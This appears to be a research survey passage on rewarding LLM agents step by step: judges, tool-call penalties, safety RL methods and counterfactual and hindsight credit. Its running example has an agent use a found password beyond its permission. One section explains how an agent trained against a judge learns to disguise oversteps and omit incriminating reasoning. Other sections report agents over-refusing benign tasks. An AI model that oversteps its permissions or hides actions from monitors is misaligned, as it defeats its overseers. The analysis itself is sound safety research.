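A second language model can check every line of a long log for bad actions, which is tedious for a person. A process reward model scores individual steps of a run instead of only its result. During training, the developer can use one as a judge and reduce the reward for each step it flags. Unlike a per-action penalty or a KL penalty, a judge can take the user's request into account. It could in principle penalise an agent for logging in with a password it found, but not for making a backup.

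### Progress, necessity and permission

Whether a judge helps against oversteps depends on what the developer asks it to rate. It could rate a step's progress (does it advance the task?), its necessity (would the task fail without it?) or its permission (does the request allow it?). On the import script, the ratings differ:

| Action | Progress | Necessary? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the faulty line | Large | Yes | Yes |
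| Reformatting an unrelated file | 0 | No | Doubtful |
| Using the password it found | +0.30 | No | No |
| Copying the data first | +0.03 | No | Yes |
| Deleting the user's old notes | 0 | No | No |

Only a judge of permission treats the backup and the password differently in the right direction. A judge of progress makes the overstep look like one of the best moves in the run. Let $V(s_t)$ be the chance of success from situation $s_t$. A perfect progress judge would score each step by how much it changes that chance, and over a whole run of $T$ steps these scores add up to

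$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right] = S - V(s_0)$$

which is the outcome reward $S$ minus a constant. Progress scores therefore favour the same actions as the outcome reward does, but they put the credit on the step that earned it. The login would get its +0.30 at the moment it happens, with much less noise than under GRPO.

A judge that checks whether each step is necessary makes two kinds of mistakes. It penalises the backup, because the repair can succeed without one. It also fails to flag a forbidden step if the task can't be done any other way, as in the ScopeBench tasks with no permitted route.

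*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each step in detail but does not consider scope. The method is meant to help agents that rarely succeed. Early in training, 96.5% of a small model's runs failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no successes, so GRPO had nothing to compare within those groups. But 72.2% of the actions in failed runs were still informative, for example because they carried out a valid step or made measurable progress.

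Before training starts, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. "Evidence" items reward a step for revealing useful information, and "Execution" items reward it for completing something the task requires. "Invalidity" items penalise actions that are malformed or that the environment can't execute. One part of the reward scores every step in isolation. The other part, weighted 0.8, counts an item only the first time a run satisfies it, so the agent can't get more reward by repeating itself.

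Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with TRCA instead of GRPO raised its success rate from 83.3% to 94.5% in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 75.0% to 83.8% in WebShop, a simulated shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were 14.1 and 7.0 percentage points.

No checklist item covers whether the user would allow an action. A successful login is a valid action by TRCA's definition, and the live data would reveal useful facts about why the import fails, so the overstep would probably earn reward as evidence. The backup would earn nothing unless the checklist mentioned it.

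### Penalising needless tool calls

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested a judge of necessity on a habit they deliberately created. They built a training set of 1,000 questions, half of them factual questions that benefit from a web search and half maths problems that benefit from a Python interpreter. Every factual question also carried a cue unrelated to whether a search was needed. The cue was a label imitating a web index entry in one version, a tag reading "REFERENCE" in another, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags in a third.

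They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO for 30 steps, using eight runs per question and no KL penalty. They tested the model on each maths problem twice, once with the cue and once without. None of the problems called for a search, so any difference in how often the model searched was due to the cue.

The judge was GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. For each tool call, it received the original question, the type of tool and the text sent to the tool, and decided whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. Each unnecessary call lowered the reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. Necessary calls earned no bonus, so the agent couldn't raise its reward by making extra calls.

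| Cue in training | Extra searches, GSM8K | With judge | Extra searches, DeepMath | With judge | GSM8K accuracy | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | +39.2 | 0.0 | +19.9 | 0.0 | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | +20.1 | +0.1 | +7.7 | +0.2 | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Answer-tag instruction | +9.5 | +0.3 | +21.7 | 0.0 | 81.6% | 91.8% |

(Extra searches are in percentage points. Accuracy is on problems with the cue. The maths problems in training came from DeepMath, while GSM8K was new to the model.)

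The judge removed nearly all the needless searches. Accuracy stayed about the same except on DeepMath with the web-index label, where the model scored 55.2% with the judge, below the 59.0% for a model trained without any cue but slightly above the 53.4% for the model that had learned the cue and had no judge.

This is the kind of accidental reinforcement that spreads between tasks. Searching earned reward on factual questions, and the cue then prompted the same habit on maths questions, where it earned none. With the answer-tag cue, the effect on DeepMath was +11.7 points when 80% of the questions with the cue were factual, but it disappeared at 70%.

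The habit also seems to depend on the agent having learned to use the tool. When Yang and colleagues attached code-related cues to the maths problems instead, the cues barely changed how often the model used Python for factual questions. During training, the model's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat in maths. The cue's meaning matters too, since a code-related cue attached to the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

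An agent that had stopped searching entirely would produce the same zeros on the maths tests. Yang and colleagues report results with the judge only for those tests, so it is unknown whether the agent still made needed searches on factual questions. The judge might penalise such searches because its standard is what "a competent model" could do without the tool. GPT-5 Nano might flag a search for a fact that a competent model could recall, even though the 7-billion-parameter model being trained has to look it up. If a search raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.30, the agent gains from searching as long as the judge wrongly flags fewer than 60% of such searches (0.30/0.5). If a search raises the chance by only 0.05, a false-flag rate of 10% cancels the gain.

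The same deduction on the import script would stop the agent from using the password, because 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. It would discourage the backup more strongly, because 0.03 − 0.50 = −0.47. The judge's instructions list double-checking as an example of an unnecessary use. If the judge considered live data essential for diagnosing the failure, it would apply the deduction only to the backup.

These results come from one training run per cue, on short tasks where a bad call could at worst waste a search. They are good evidence that a judge can remove accidental habits. Because none of the needless searches helped the agent succeed, the results provide little evidence about how a judge would handle out-of-scope actions that do.

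### Teaching agents to ask or refuse

Three other methods come closer to judging permission, but their training data consists largely of dangerous requests and planted instructions.

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, label each user request as benign, malicious or sensitive and reward the agent according to the label. For a benign request, the agent must make a valid tool call without asking for confirmation. For a malicious request, it must refuse and make no calls. For a sensitive request, it must ask first and then follow the answer, which the training environment picks at random. The same rule applies to malicious tool outputs. A program checks most of these rules, and a trained classifier recognises refusals.

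Because the label applies to the whole request, this reward can't detect an overstep in an ordinary task. Repairing the import script is a benign request, so the agent would keep its reward if it logged in with the password but lose it if it asked the user first.

The method also fails to distinguish risk from scope. In one of the team's examples, a system administrator asks the agent to remove temporary files from a named directory, and the trained agent asks for approval to delete that directory, even though the user had just requested that deletion.

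*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge but has it compare whole runs. Its method, MOSAIC, lets the agent write an explicit safety check before any action and gives it a tool for refusing. The agent attempts each task four times, and the judge picks the safer and more appropriate run in every pair. A run gets 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie. The total reward also includes points for correct formatting and a penalty for long-winded turns.

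Suppose the judge always prefers an import repair that respects the limits to one that uses the password, and otherwise declares a tie. In any mix of four runs, each run that respects the limits scores exactly 2 points more than each run that uses the password. But if all four use the password, each scores 1.5 points and the agent learns nothing, so comparison works best before a habit has become universal.

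The team chose to compare runs because many end alike but differ in when they went wrong. An agent that follows a planted instruction and stops late can get a similar score to one that refuses at once. On a Qwen2.5 model, scoring each run separately lowered refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 79% and raised the success rate of directly injected instructions from 42% to 51%. It also slightly raised the completion rate on benign tasks, from 84% to 89%.

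*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses a checklist. GPT-5.1 wrote criteria for each training task in four categories: which tools the agent uses, what it sends to them, what it tells the user, and whether it helps. A typical criterion requires a call to a particular tool. Programs check all the criteria except those for refusals, which need a judge model. Most of the judging therefore happens before training, when GPT-5.1 writes the criteria.

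The table compares each method's main safety result with a result on harmless tasks. BFCL measures whether a model calls tools correctly.

| Method | Model | Safety, before → after | Harmless tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 15.3 → 50.1 (higher is safer) | BFCL-Live: 75.2 → 54.7 |
| Sha and colleagues | 14 billion | 31.9 → 43.5 (higher is safer) | BFCL-Live: 74.8 → 42.2 |
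| MOSAIC | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 (lower is safer) | Completed: 90% → 84% |
| MOSAIC | Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 (lower is safer) | Completed: 44% → 85% |
| MOSAIC | Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 (lower is safer) | Completed: 78% → 91% |
| RUBAS | Qwen3-8B | 52.7 → 15.9 (lower is safer) | BFCL: 83.7 → 79.5 |
| RUBAS | Qwen3-14B | 54.8 → 24.8 (lower is safer) | BFCL: 85.3 → 82.5 |
| RUBAS | GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 → 28.2 (lower is safer) | BFCL: 68.4 → 71.0 |

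(The safety measures are, in order, a score on Agent-SafetyBench, a harm score on malicious requests, and an average risk over four benchmarks. The rows for Sha and colleagues are for models trained against both malicious users and malicious tools.)

Sha and colleagues claim to have preserved strong utility on benign tasks. Their 14-billion-parameter model's results support this on their own test, where it rose from 75.0 to 94.6, but not on the public BFCL benchmark, where it lost 28 points on the main set and 33 on BFCL-Live. The BFCL results are the better guide to performance on other tasks, because their own test is likely to resemble the training tasks.

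Training the 14-billion-parameter model only on user requests made it more vulnerable to instructions planted in tool outputs, which succeeded 51.4% of the time, up from 12.4%. Adding malicious tools to the training cut their success rate to 3.0%.

MOSAIC's effect depended on how cautious the model was at the start. Phi-4 refused 43% of benign tasks before MOSAIC and 19% after, but it became somewhat less safe. Qwen3-4B completed nearly twice as many benign tasks, largely because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning. The most relevant results for scope come from PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents disclose private information during ordinary work. MOSAIC reduced Qwen2.5-7B's leak rate from 32% to 26%, and the model became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but its helpfulness also fell, from 0.87 to 0.76.

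Loye and colleagues also compared their checklist with a plain judge, a separate safety model that gave each run a single verdict of safe or unsafe. For Qwen3-8B, the plain judge reduced average risk to 26.0, while the checklist reduced it to 15.9 with almost the same BFCL score. After training with the plain judge, GLM-4.7-Flash stopped producing usable tool calls, and its BFCL score fell to 0.0. Its risk score was still better than with the checklist, at 20.7 against 28.2, because an agent can do little harm without usable tool calls. A reward modelled on the rules of Sha and colleagues had the same result.

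More checks didn't always improve the safety score either. Removing the criteria for what the agent sends to its tools raised the safety score by 6.2 points and lowered the BFCL score by 3.8.

None of the three studies reports how often agents take unrequested actions on ordinary long tasks. RUBAS limited its runs to four turns, and of its 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful requests and 118 were benign. An agent can learn to refuse a request to steal credentials and still use a password it finds while fixing a script. In one encouraging example, the agent trained with RUBAS asked for confirmation when given a vague request to "clear unnecessary files", while most agents trained with other methods deleted files, but one case doesn't show how often it would ask.

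### When step penalties hurt

Penalizing an agent's bad steps can lower its performance even when no other steps are penalized by mistake. *KnowCoder-A1* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by querying a large database of facts, and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. A separate experiment also deducted 0.2 for every query that used a relation or type the agent had not yet seen in the database, and for every query that timed out, up to a total of 0.5. A program can check both conditions, so the penalty did not depend on a judge that could make mistakes.

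The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.

| Step penalties | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| Second phase of training only | 73.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| From the start | 71.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |

The penalties lowered the score on all three question sets, and lowered it most when they applied from the start. The researchers suggest that the penalties discouraged trial and error too early, since a run with a failed query can still find the right answer. The database's error messages help the agent correct its next query.

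Yang and colleagues used a larger deduction without such a loss, probably because a needless search contributes nothing to a maths problem, whereas a failed query often helps the agent find one that works. An agent repairing the import script also has to try commands that fail. A scope judge that confused clumsy steps with forbidden ones would interfere with these attempts, particularly early in training, when most of the agent's steps are clumsy.

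Delaying penalties until the agent is competent seems sensible, but outcome reward would strengthen the password habit in the meantime. KnowCoder-A1's results don't show whether the delay is worthwhile, because the penalised steps were errors rather than out-of-scope actions.

### The cost of false alarms

A scope judge has to find rare events, which makes even a low rate of false alarms expensive. Suppose one step in 200 is out of scope, and the judge flags 95% of those steps but also 3% of innocent ones. Of 10,000 steps, 50 are out of scope and the judge catches 47.5 of them on average. It also flags about 298.5 of the 9,950 innocent steps. Only about 14% of its flags are right:

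$$\frac{47.5}{47.5 + 298.5} \approx 0.14$$

The judge can still be useful for training despite that figure. If each flag deducts 0.5, using the password reduces the reward by 0.475 on average, while an innocent step reduces it by 0.015. The password raises the chance of success by only 0.30, so using it lowers the expected reward overall. This remains true as long as the judge catches it more than 60% of the time.

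False flags add up over a run's innocent steps. A run with 40 such steps gets 1.2 false flags on average, which lowers its expected reward by 0.6. If the import repair takes 40 steps and succeeds with probability 0.60, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, the same as for stopping at once. If the repair took any longer, its expected reward would be lower than for stopping. In effect, false flags are a per-action penalty of 0.015, with the same bias against long tasks.

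The judge's mistaken deductions also add noise to the reward. Over 40 in-scope steps, their total has a standard deviation of about 0.54, compared with 0.49 for success or failure. More of the variation in reward would therefore come from the judge's mistakes than from whether the agent repaired the script.

GRPO makes this worse because it gives every step in a run the same credit. Yang and colleagues add the deductions to the run's total reward, so a flag on one call also counts against the correct calls around it. This matters little in a run with a handful of calls, but it defeats the purpose of judging each step in a run of 64 turns.

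Making a backup raises the agent's chance of success by 0.03, so at a deduction of 0.5 the agent keeps making backups only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than 6% of them. An average false-alarm rate of 3% across all actions doesn't guarantee this, because the judge may wrongly flag copying a user's data more often than running a test.

Capping the total deduction protects long runs but weakens the deterrent. With a cap of one deduction per run, 70% of clean 40-step runs still get a false flag and lose 0.5. Adding the password login raises the chance of a flag to 98.5%, which increases the average deduction by only about 0.14. The login gains 0.30, so the overstep again raises the run's net reward.

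Reducing false alarms works much better. If a second judge checked every flag, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, both judges would flag only 0.09% of innocent steps, and only those would lose reward. About 83% of the confirmed flags would be correct, and 40 innocent steps would lose 0.018 in total. The penalty for the password would still be 0.45. However, two language models trained on similar text will probably misjudge many of the same steps, so the real improvement would be smaller.

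These error rates are all invented, because none of the studies here reports its judge's error rate for scope. The closest measurement comes from ScopeBench, where experts confirmed 36 of the judge's 50 flags. Violations were common in those tasks, so a smaller share of the same judge's flags would be correct on ordinary work, where violations are rarer.

### What the judge needs to read

The judge that Yang and colleagues used received a question and one tool call. This is enough to recognise that a web search won't help with arithmetic. It isn't enough to recognise the overstep on the import script, because the login command would look exactly the same if the user had supplied the password. To tell the difference, the judge needs:

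- the user's full request and any standing instructions, such as a company's rules on live data;
- the earlier steps, which show that the password came from a neighbouring file;
- the user's answers to any questions the agent asked, since one of them may have given permission;
- the state of the files, because deleting a directory is harmless if the agent created it a minute ago.

Giving the judge all this context takes a lot of compute. If the judge reread the whole history at every turn of a software task with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, it would process around 4 million tokens per run and more than 30 million per group of eight runs, although reusing earlier computation would reduce this. A developer could send the judge only tool calls that change something or touch sensitive material, but the judge would then miss some unauthorised reads, which are a common kind of out-of-scope action.

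Even with more context, a judge can't be sure what the user would have wanted. Many requests don't mention backups, neighbouring files or live data, and people can disagree even about written limits, as the ScopeBench annotators did. Some of the judge's apparent errors will therefore be reasonable disagreements about what is in scope. A developer can reduce these by writing the limits into the training tasks and giving them to the judge. The agent doesn't have to see the same limits, and it may get better at inferring them if it doesn't.

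### Harmless steps that add up

Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent can turn a benign request into an unsafe operation "through a sequence of individually plausible steps". While working on the import script, the agent might read a settings file to learn where the data is stored, copy a few lines from it into a test configuration, and then run the project's own connection test. Each step looks like normal debugging, but by the end the agent has logged in to the live database with a password that nobody gave it.

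A judge with the full history could flag the connection test. But other oversteps build up gradually, and there may be no obvious point where the agent goes out of scope. For example, the agent might improve the export script through a dozen small edits, of which the first was perhaps necessary for the repair and the last clearly wasn't. Gradual expansion like this would fit the tests by Cao and colleagues, in which task violations came late.

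Judging the run as a whole, as MOSAIC does, makes the overall result easier to recognise, but the agent gets only one score and has to learn over many runs which steps caused it. A developer could combine the two approaches, using a whole-run judge to decide whether to deduct anything and a step judge to decide which steps lose points. None of these studies tests that combination.

### Learning to get past the judge

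Training against a judge rewards runs that the judge doesn't flag, whether they respect the limits or overstep them in a way the judge fails to recognise. For example, an agent might use the password openly, which the judge catches 95% of the time, or in a disguised form, which it catches 20% of the time. If using the password gains 0.30 and being caught deducts 0.5, open use has a net value of 0.30 − 0.475 = −0.175 and disguised use has a net value of 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20. Training would make open use rarer and disguised use more common.

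The developer could easily mistake this for success. If the agent used the password openly in half of its runs before training, the judge would flag the login in 47.5% of runs. If it uses the disguised form in 95% of runs afterwards, the judge flags only 19%, a drop of more than half even though the oversteps have almost doubled. This can happen whenever the disguised form sometimes occurs by chance and then earns more reward, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

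Two of the studies describe milder versions of this problem. Sha and colleagues at first penalised the model for using tool-call tags when responding to a malicious request. They found that it could still try to call tools without the tags, so they added the refusal classifier. Loye and colleagues deduct 0.6 when the agent's final response contains no reasoning, because an agent might otherwise omit its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. Both cases involve gaps in simple checks, so they are weak evidence about how well an agent could learn to hide an overstep from a capable judge.

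The concern is greatest when the judge also reads the agent's reasoning. If a plan to use the password lowers the reward, the agent can raise it by using the password without writing the plan down. The reasoning would then no longer show what the agent was doing. MOSAIC has this risk because the complete runs its judge compares include the agent's plans and safety checks.

Some developers respond by hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge, which then scores only actions and their effects. The agent gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent, and people can still read that reasoning to look for problems. The judge loses some evidence about why the agent took a step, but this is often tolerable for questions of scope because the action log already shows, for example, where the agent got a password.

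Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge doesn't stop the agent from learning to disguise its actions. It may not fully protect the reasoning either, because the same weights produce both, so training that changes the agent's actions can also change its reasoning. A developer therefore needs a check that plays no part in the reward, such as running the agent on tasks with known opportunities to overstep and comparing files, logins and network connections before and after each run. If the judge flags fewer actions but the check finds no fewer oversteps, the agent has learned to get past the judge.

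## Counterfactual and leave-one-out credit for single actions

Counterfactual credit estimates what a step contributed by comparing the result with what would have happened without it, rather than by asking a judge to assess the step. This addresses the main weakness of GRPO, which is that it gives every action in a run the same advantage, and it doesn't require anyone to write down the scope of the request. But it measures only a step's contribution to success, not whether the user would permit the step.

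### Leaving out a run or leaving out an action

The term "leave-one-out" has two meanings here, and only one of them concerns single actions. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, leaves out a run. The agent makes $G$ runs on the same task, and the advantage of run $i$ is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

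If five of eight attempts at the import script succeed, RLOO gives each success 1 − 4/7 = +0.43 and each failure 0 − 5/7 = −0.71. Every action in a run still gets the same value. If a successful run includes a login with the password, a reformatted file and the repair, all three get +0.43, so RLOO reinforces extra actions as GRPO does.

Leaving out an action is an older idea from research on teams of agents that share a single reward, where one member can profit from its colleagues' work. Difference rewards pay each member the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that member. If the actions in a run are treated as the team, the credit for action $a_t$ is

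$$D_t = R(\text{run}) - R(\text{run without } a_t)$$

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) compares the action with an average of everything the member might have done instead. For one agent acting alone, this becomes

$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. With a single agent, this is simply the advantage in the policy-gradient formula, which GRPO approximates with one number per run.

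### Exact credit on the import script

Suppose a developer could calculate both kinds of credit perfectly, and the agent takes each extra action half the time.

| Extra action | Difference reward | COMA credit if taken | COMA credit if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting an unrelated file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Using the password it found | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Copying the data first | +0.03 | +0.015 | −0.015 |

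Both versions give the same expected push on an extra action, $q(1-q)$ times its effect on the success rate. Plain outcome reward also gives this expected push, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Exact credit therefore removes noise from training without changing its direction.

Training therefore no longer reinforces reformatting by chance, and it credits the backup's small gain in every group of runs. But it credits the password's gain just as reliably, so the agent is at least as likely as before to learn that overstep.

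Giving an action zero credit doesn't discourage it. If the rate of reformatting has already drifted up to 50% of runs, exact credit leaves it there. Adding a small per-action penalty to exact credit would work well, because without noise the penalty would lower the rate steadily from the first group.

A neutral habit can also spread even when its credit is correct, either because the agent shows it mostly in careful runs or because it earns reward in another repository.

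### Replaying from a saved state

The most direct way to estimate an action's contribution is to run the agent with and without it. The developer saves the state of the environment and the agent's context just before the action, then runs the agent from that point several times each way. The action's credit is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. This works even in cases where, as Zhang proved, logs alone can't show whether the action helped.

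Replaying a 100-step run is expensive. A continuation from step $t$ takes about $100 - t$ further steps, so one continuation for every step takes

$$99 + 98 + \dots + 1 + 0 = 4{,}950$$

steps, or about 50 complete runs. One continuation each is far too few, because each ends only in success or failure. To measure the password's gain of 0.30 with a standard error of half that size takes about 15 continuations each way. Doing this at every step would cost 148,500 steps, the equivalent of nearly 1,500 runs, to score a single run. The backup's gain of 0.03 would need about 2,100 continuations each way to reach the same relative precision.

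Replay is more practical for a few suspicious steps. Testing three steps halfway through the run, 15 times with each step and 15 times without it, takes 4,500 steps, or the equivalent of 45 full runs. That is too much computation for every run in training, but a developer could do it to measure how much an overstep helps.

The developer also has to define "without the action" precisely. If the agent skips the login at step 12 but can still log in at step 13, and does so half the time, its success rate after skipping is 0.75 instead of 0.60, and the measured credit falls from +0.30 to +0.15. To measure the full +0.30, the developer has to block the login for the rest of the replay. Some actions can't be replayed outside a simulation, because restoring a disk image doesn't recall an email or undo a change to someone else's server.

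### When removing one action misleads

Even with perfect replay, leave-one-out credit can be misleading when the effects of actions depend on each other. Suppose the agent finds two passwords, each of which opens the live database, and uses both. Removing either login changes nothing because the other still works, so each overstep gets zero credit, even though together they raised the success rate by 0.30.

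The opposite error occurs when two actions work only together. If the agent must read a settings file to learn the database's address before logging in, removing either step loses the whole 0.30. Each step therefore gets +0.30, and the total credit is twice the real gain. Reading the file may be legitimate, but it gets as much credit as the login.

| Two actions that together add 0.30 | Remove one at a time | Average over both orders |
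|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | +0.15 and +0.15 |
| Both are necessary | +0.30 and +0.30 | +0.15 and +0.15 |

The last column is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result. Each action's share is the average change in the result when that action is added, taken over every possible order of adding the actions. The shares always add up to the real gain, but a run of 100 actions has $2^{100}$ possible subsets, so a developer could only sample a few orders.

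Crediting each step with the change it makes in the chance of success, as a perfect progress judge would, avoids double counting with less computation. In the two-password case, the first login gets +0.30 and the second gets 0. When both steps are necessary, the split depends on how the agent usually behaves. If it logs in half the time after reading the settings file, reading gets +0.15 and logging in gets the other +0.15.

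### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Cheaper methods use runs that training has already produced. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for moments when several runs on a task reached exactly the same state and then took different actions. As Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, describe it, the method works in four steps:

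1. It groups all the steps that start from the same state $s$, called an anchor state.
2. It gives each step a return $R = \gamma^{T-t} r$, the final reward discounted by how many steps remained.
3. It subtracts the group's mean return and usually divides by its standard deviation, which gives a step advantage $A_S$.
4. It adds this to the advantage of the whole run, $A_E$:

$$A = A_E + \omega A_S$$

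Suppose four import runs open the neighbouring file and see the password. Two log in and succeed. The other two don't log in, and one succeeds while the other fails. Ignoring the discount, the mean return is 0.75, and the step advantages are +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. The average advantage is +0.58 for logging in and −0.58 for not logging in, so GiGPO credits the overstep at the step where the agent chose it.

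With so few runs, later events can easily distort the comparison. Wang and colleagues give an example from WebShop, the simulated online shop, where two runs correctly selected the requested flavour of meat snack. One completed the purchase in 8 steps, while the other visited more pages and took 23. GiGPO gave the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

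Another of their examples shows accidental reinforcement. An agent in ALFWorld, the simulated household, had to put a cooled pot on a stove, but in four runs it washed the pot, which doesn't cool it. One of those runs still succeeded because of later actions. GiGPO gave the washing a credit of +4.13 in that run and −0.74 in each of the three failures. The average was +0.48, so the finer credit reinforced an action that nobody requested and that didn't help with the task.

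### Shrinking unreliable estimates

AdaStep replaces GiGPO's fixed $\omega$ with a weight for each anchor state. The weight is the share of the variation in returns that comes from the choice of action:

$$w(s) = \frac{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\text{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}$$

The numerator measures how much the actions differ in expected return. The second term in the denominator measures how much returns vary when the action stays the same. The weight is 1 if the return depends only on the action and 0 if it depends only on later events. Wang and colleagues show that this weight minimises the expected squared error of the step advantage if the returns in a group are independent samples.

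In the snack example, AdaStep changed the two advantages to 1.07 and 0.35, so the correct click had a positive advantage in both runs. For the washed pot, it gave 0.86 and −0.56, which averages −0.21, so the useless action became slightly less likely instead of more likely.

On the import script, with each action taken half the time and no discount, the exact weight is 0 for reformatting, 0.12 for the password and about 0.001 for the backup. The method would therefore remove nearly all of the backup's step credit but keep about an eighth of the password's. The backup would still benefit from the ordinary run-level advantage, but step credit was supposed to improve on that noisy signal. Suppressing the backup's credit is statistically sensible because an effect of 0.03 is very hard to detect among successes and failures, but a method designed to ignore noise will also tend to give little credit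 to precautions that are rarely needed.

Weights estimated from a few runs are less selective. Suppose two of four runs reformat the file, and two of the four succeed. If reformatting has no effect, there is still a one in three chance that both successes come from runs that made the same choice about reformatting. The estimated weight is then 1, although the true weight is 0. When a group has only one observation of an action, AdaStep can't estimate a weight and uses 1. Wang and colleagues tested using 0 instead, which lowered success from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop. Noisy step credit was evidently better for success than none, but luck can also most easily reinforce a neutral action in these groups.

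These comparisons all need states that recur. ALFWorld and WebShop give the agent a list of permitted moves and describe situations in standard text, so different runs often pass through identical states. Two agents repairing the import script would start from the same files, but after a few differently worded edits they might never share a state again. GiGPO and AdaStep would then add little to the run-level advantage for most of a long software task. Wang and colleagues list environments without matching states as an open problem.

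### Hindsight credit

Another approach starts from the result and works backwards. Once a run has succeeded, one can ask how likely each of its actions would have been if the success had been known in advance. Bayes' rule links this hindsight probability $h$ to the action's contribution:

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

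A ratio above 1 means the action made success more likely. When the agent uses the password half the time, its overall success rate is 0.75, so the ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.20 for using the password and 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 for not using it. The ratio is 1.02 for making the backup and exactly 1 for reformatting. Perfect hindsight credit therefore ranks the three actions in the same order as difference rewards.

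*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hindsight probability with the language model itself. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and has the model score the actions it already took, without generating new ones. HCAPO divides each score by the average score in the run, limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the discounted reward. It then standardises the result across the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. The scoring took 8.3% of training time.

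*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that HCAPO, unlike the formula, never divides by the action's probability in its original context. An action that was always likely, such as listing the files in a directory, can therefore get a high score even if knowing the outcome makes it no more likely. An unusual but decisive action, such as the login, can get a low score. *RELACE*'s own method scores each action with and without the outcome in the prompt, but the paper describes the resulting weights as measures of relevance, not of causal contribution. Both methods rely on the model's estimate of which actions fit a successful run, and neither tries an alternative action.

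That sense is less reliable for preparatory steps. Tan and colleagues found that the model readily identified the final cleaning of an object in ALFWorld as useful, but sometimes gave lower scores to going to the right place or opening a container first. Averaging each step's credit with the next step's raised success from 91.4% to 96.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Making a backup is also a preparatory step, and most successful runs never need the backup, so a model scoring the run afterwards would probably give that step little credit.

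HCAPO also sets any negative correction in a successful run to zero, to avoid punishing useful steps by mistake. A needless step in such a run therefore keeps the full positive advantage that GRPO gives it, though the correction can still leave it with less credit than neighbouring steps.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the hindsight ratio without querying the model. If each action leads to only one next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the ratio is the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. GraphHCA combines all the runs in a group into a graph, merges identical states, and estimates the chance of success at each state from the states that followed it. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of that estimate. These calculations added 0.062% to the time per training step. Unlike HCAPO, GraphHCA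 can also give credit to a useful step in a failed run if other runs succeeded from the state that step led to.

### A hidden charge for extra steps

The practical versions of these methods do discourage some neutral actions, because they discount the reward by the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues explain that without the discount, a detour might go unpenalized once identical states are merged. With their discount of 0.95 per step, an extra action is worth taking only if it multiplies the chance of success by at least 1/0.95, or about 1.053. On the import script, the backup would have to raise that chance from 0.60 to more than 0.632, but it raises it only to 0.63.

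GraphHCA then standardises the credit among actions taken from the same state. If two actions are each taken in half the visits to a state, the better one gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however small the difference between them.

| Extra action | Discounted chance with it | Chance without it | Standardised credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting an unrelated file | 0.570 | 0.600 | −1 |
| Copying the data first | 0.5985 | 0.600 | −1 |
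| Using the password it found | 0.855 | 0.600 | +1 |

With exact estimates, GraphHCA would discourage reformatting and backups equally strongly and encourage the overstep. Per group and per unit of learning rate, the step credit would lower the log-odds of making a backup by 0.5, while the outcome reward would raise them by only 0.014. In a real group of eight runs, the estimates would be too rough to detect a difference of 0.0015, so the sign of the backup's credit would be close to random. The password's advantage is large enough to be detected more often. If the password also shortened the run, the discount would favour it further.

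A larger implicit penalty from discounting also reduced success. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.75 and then 0.55, success on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 95.7% to 93.3% and then 90.7%. They suggest that heavy discounting can favour a short, unreliable route over a longer, more reliable one, and that it makes the values of distant states too small to distinguish.

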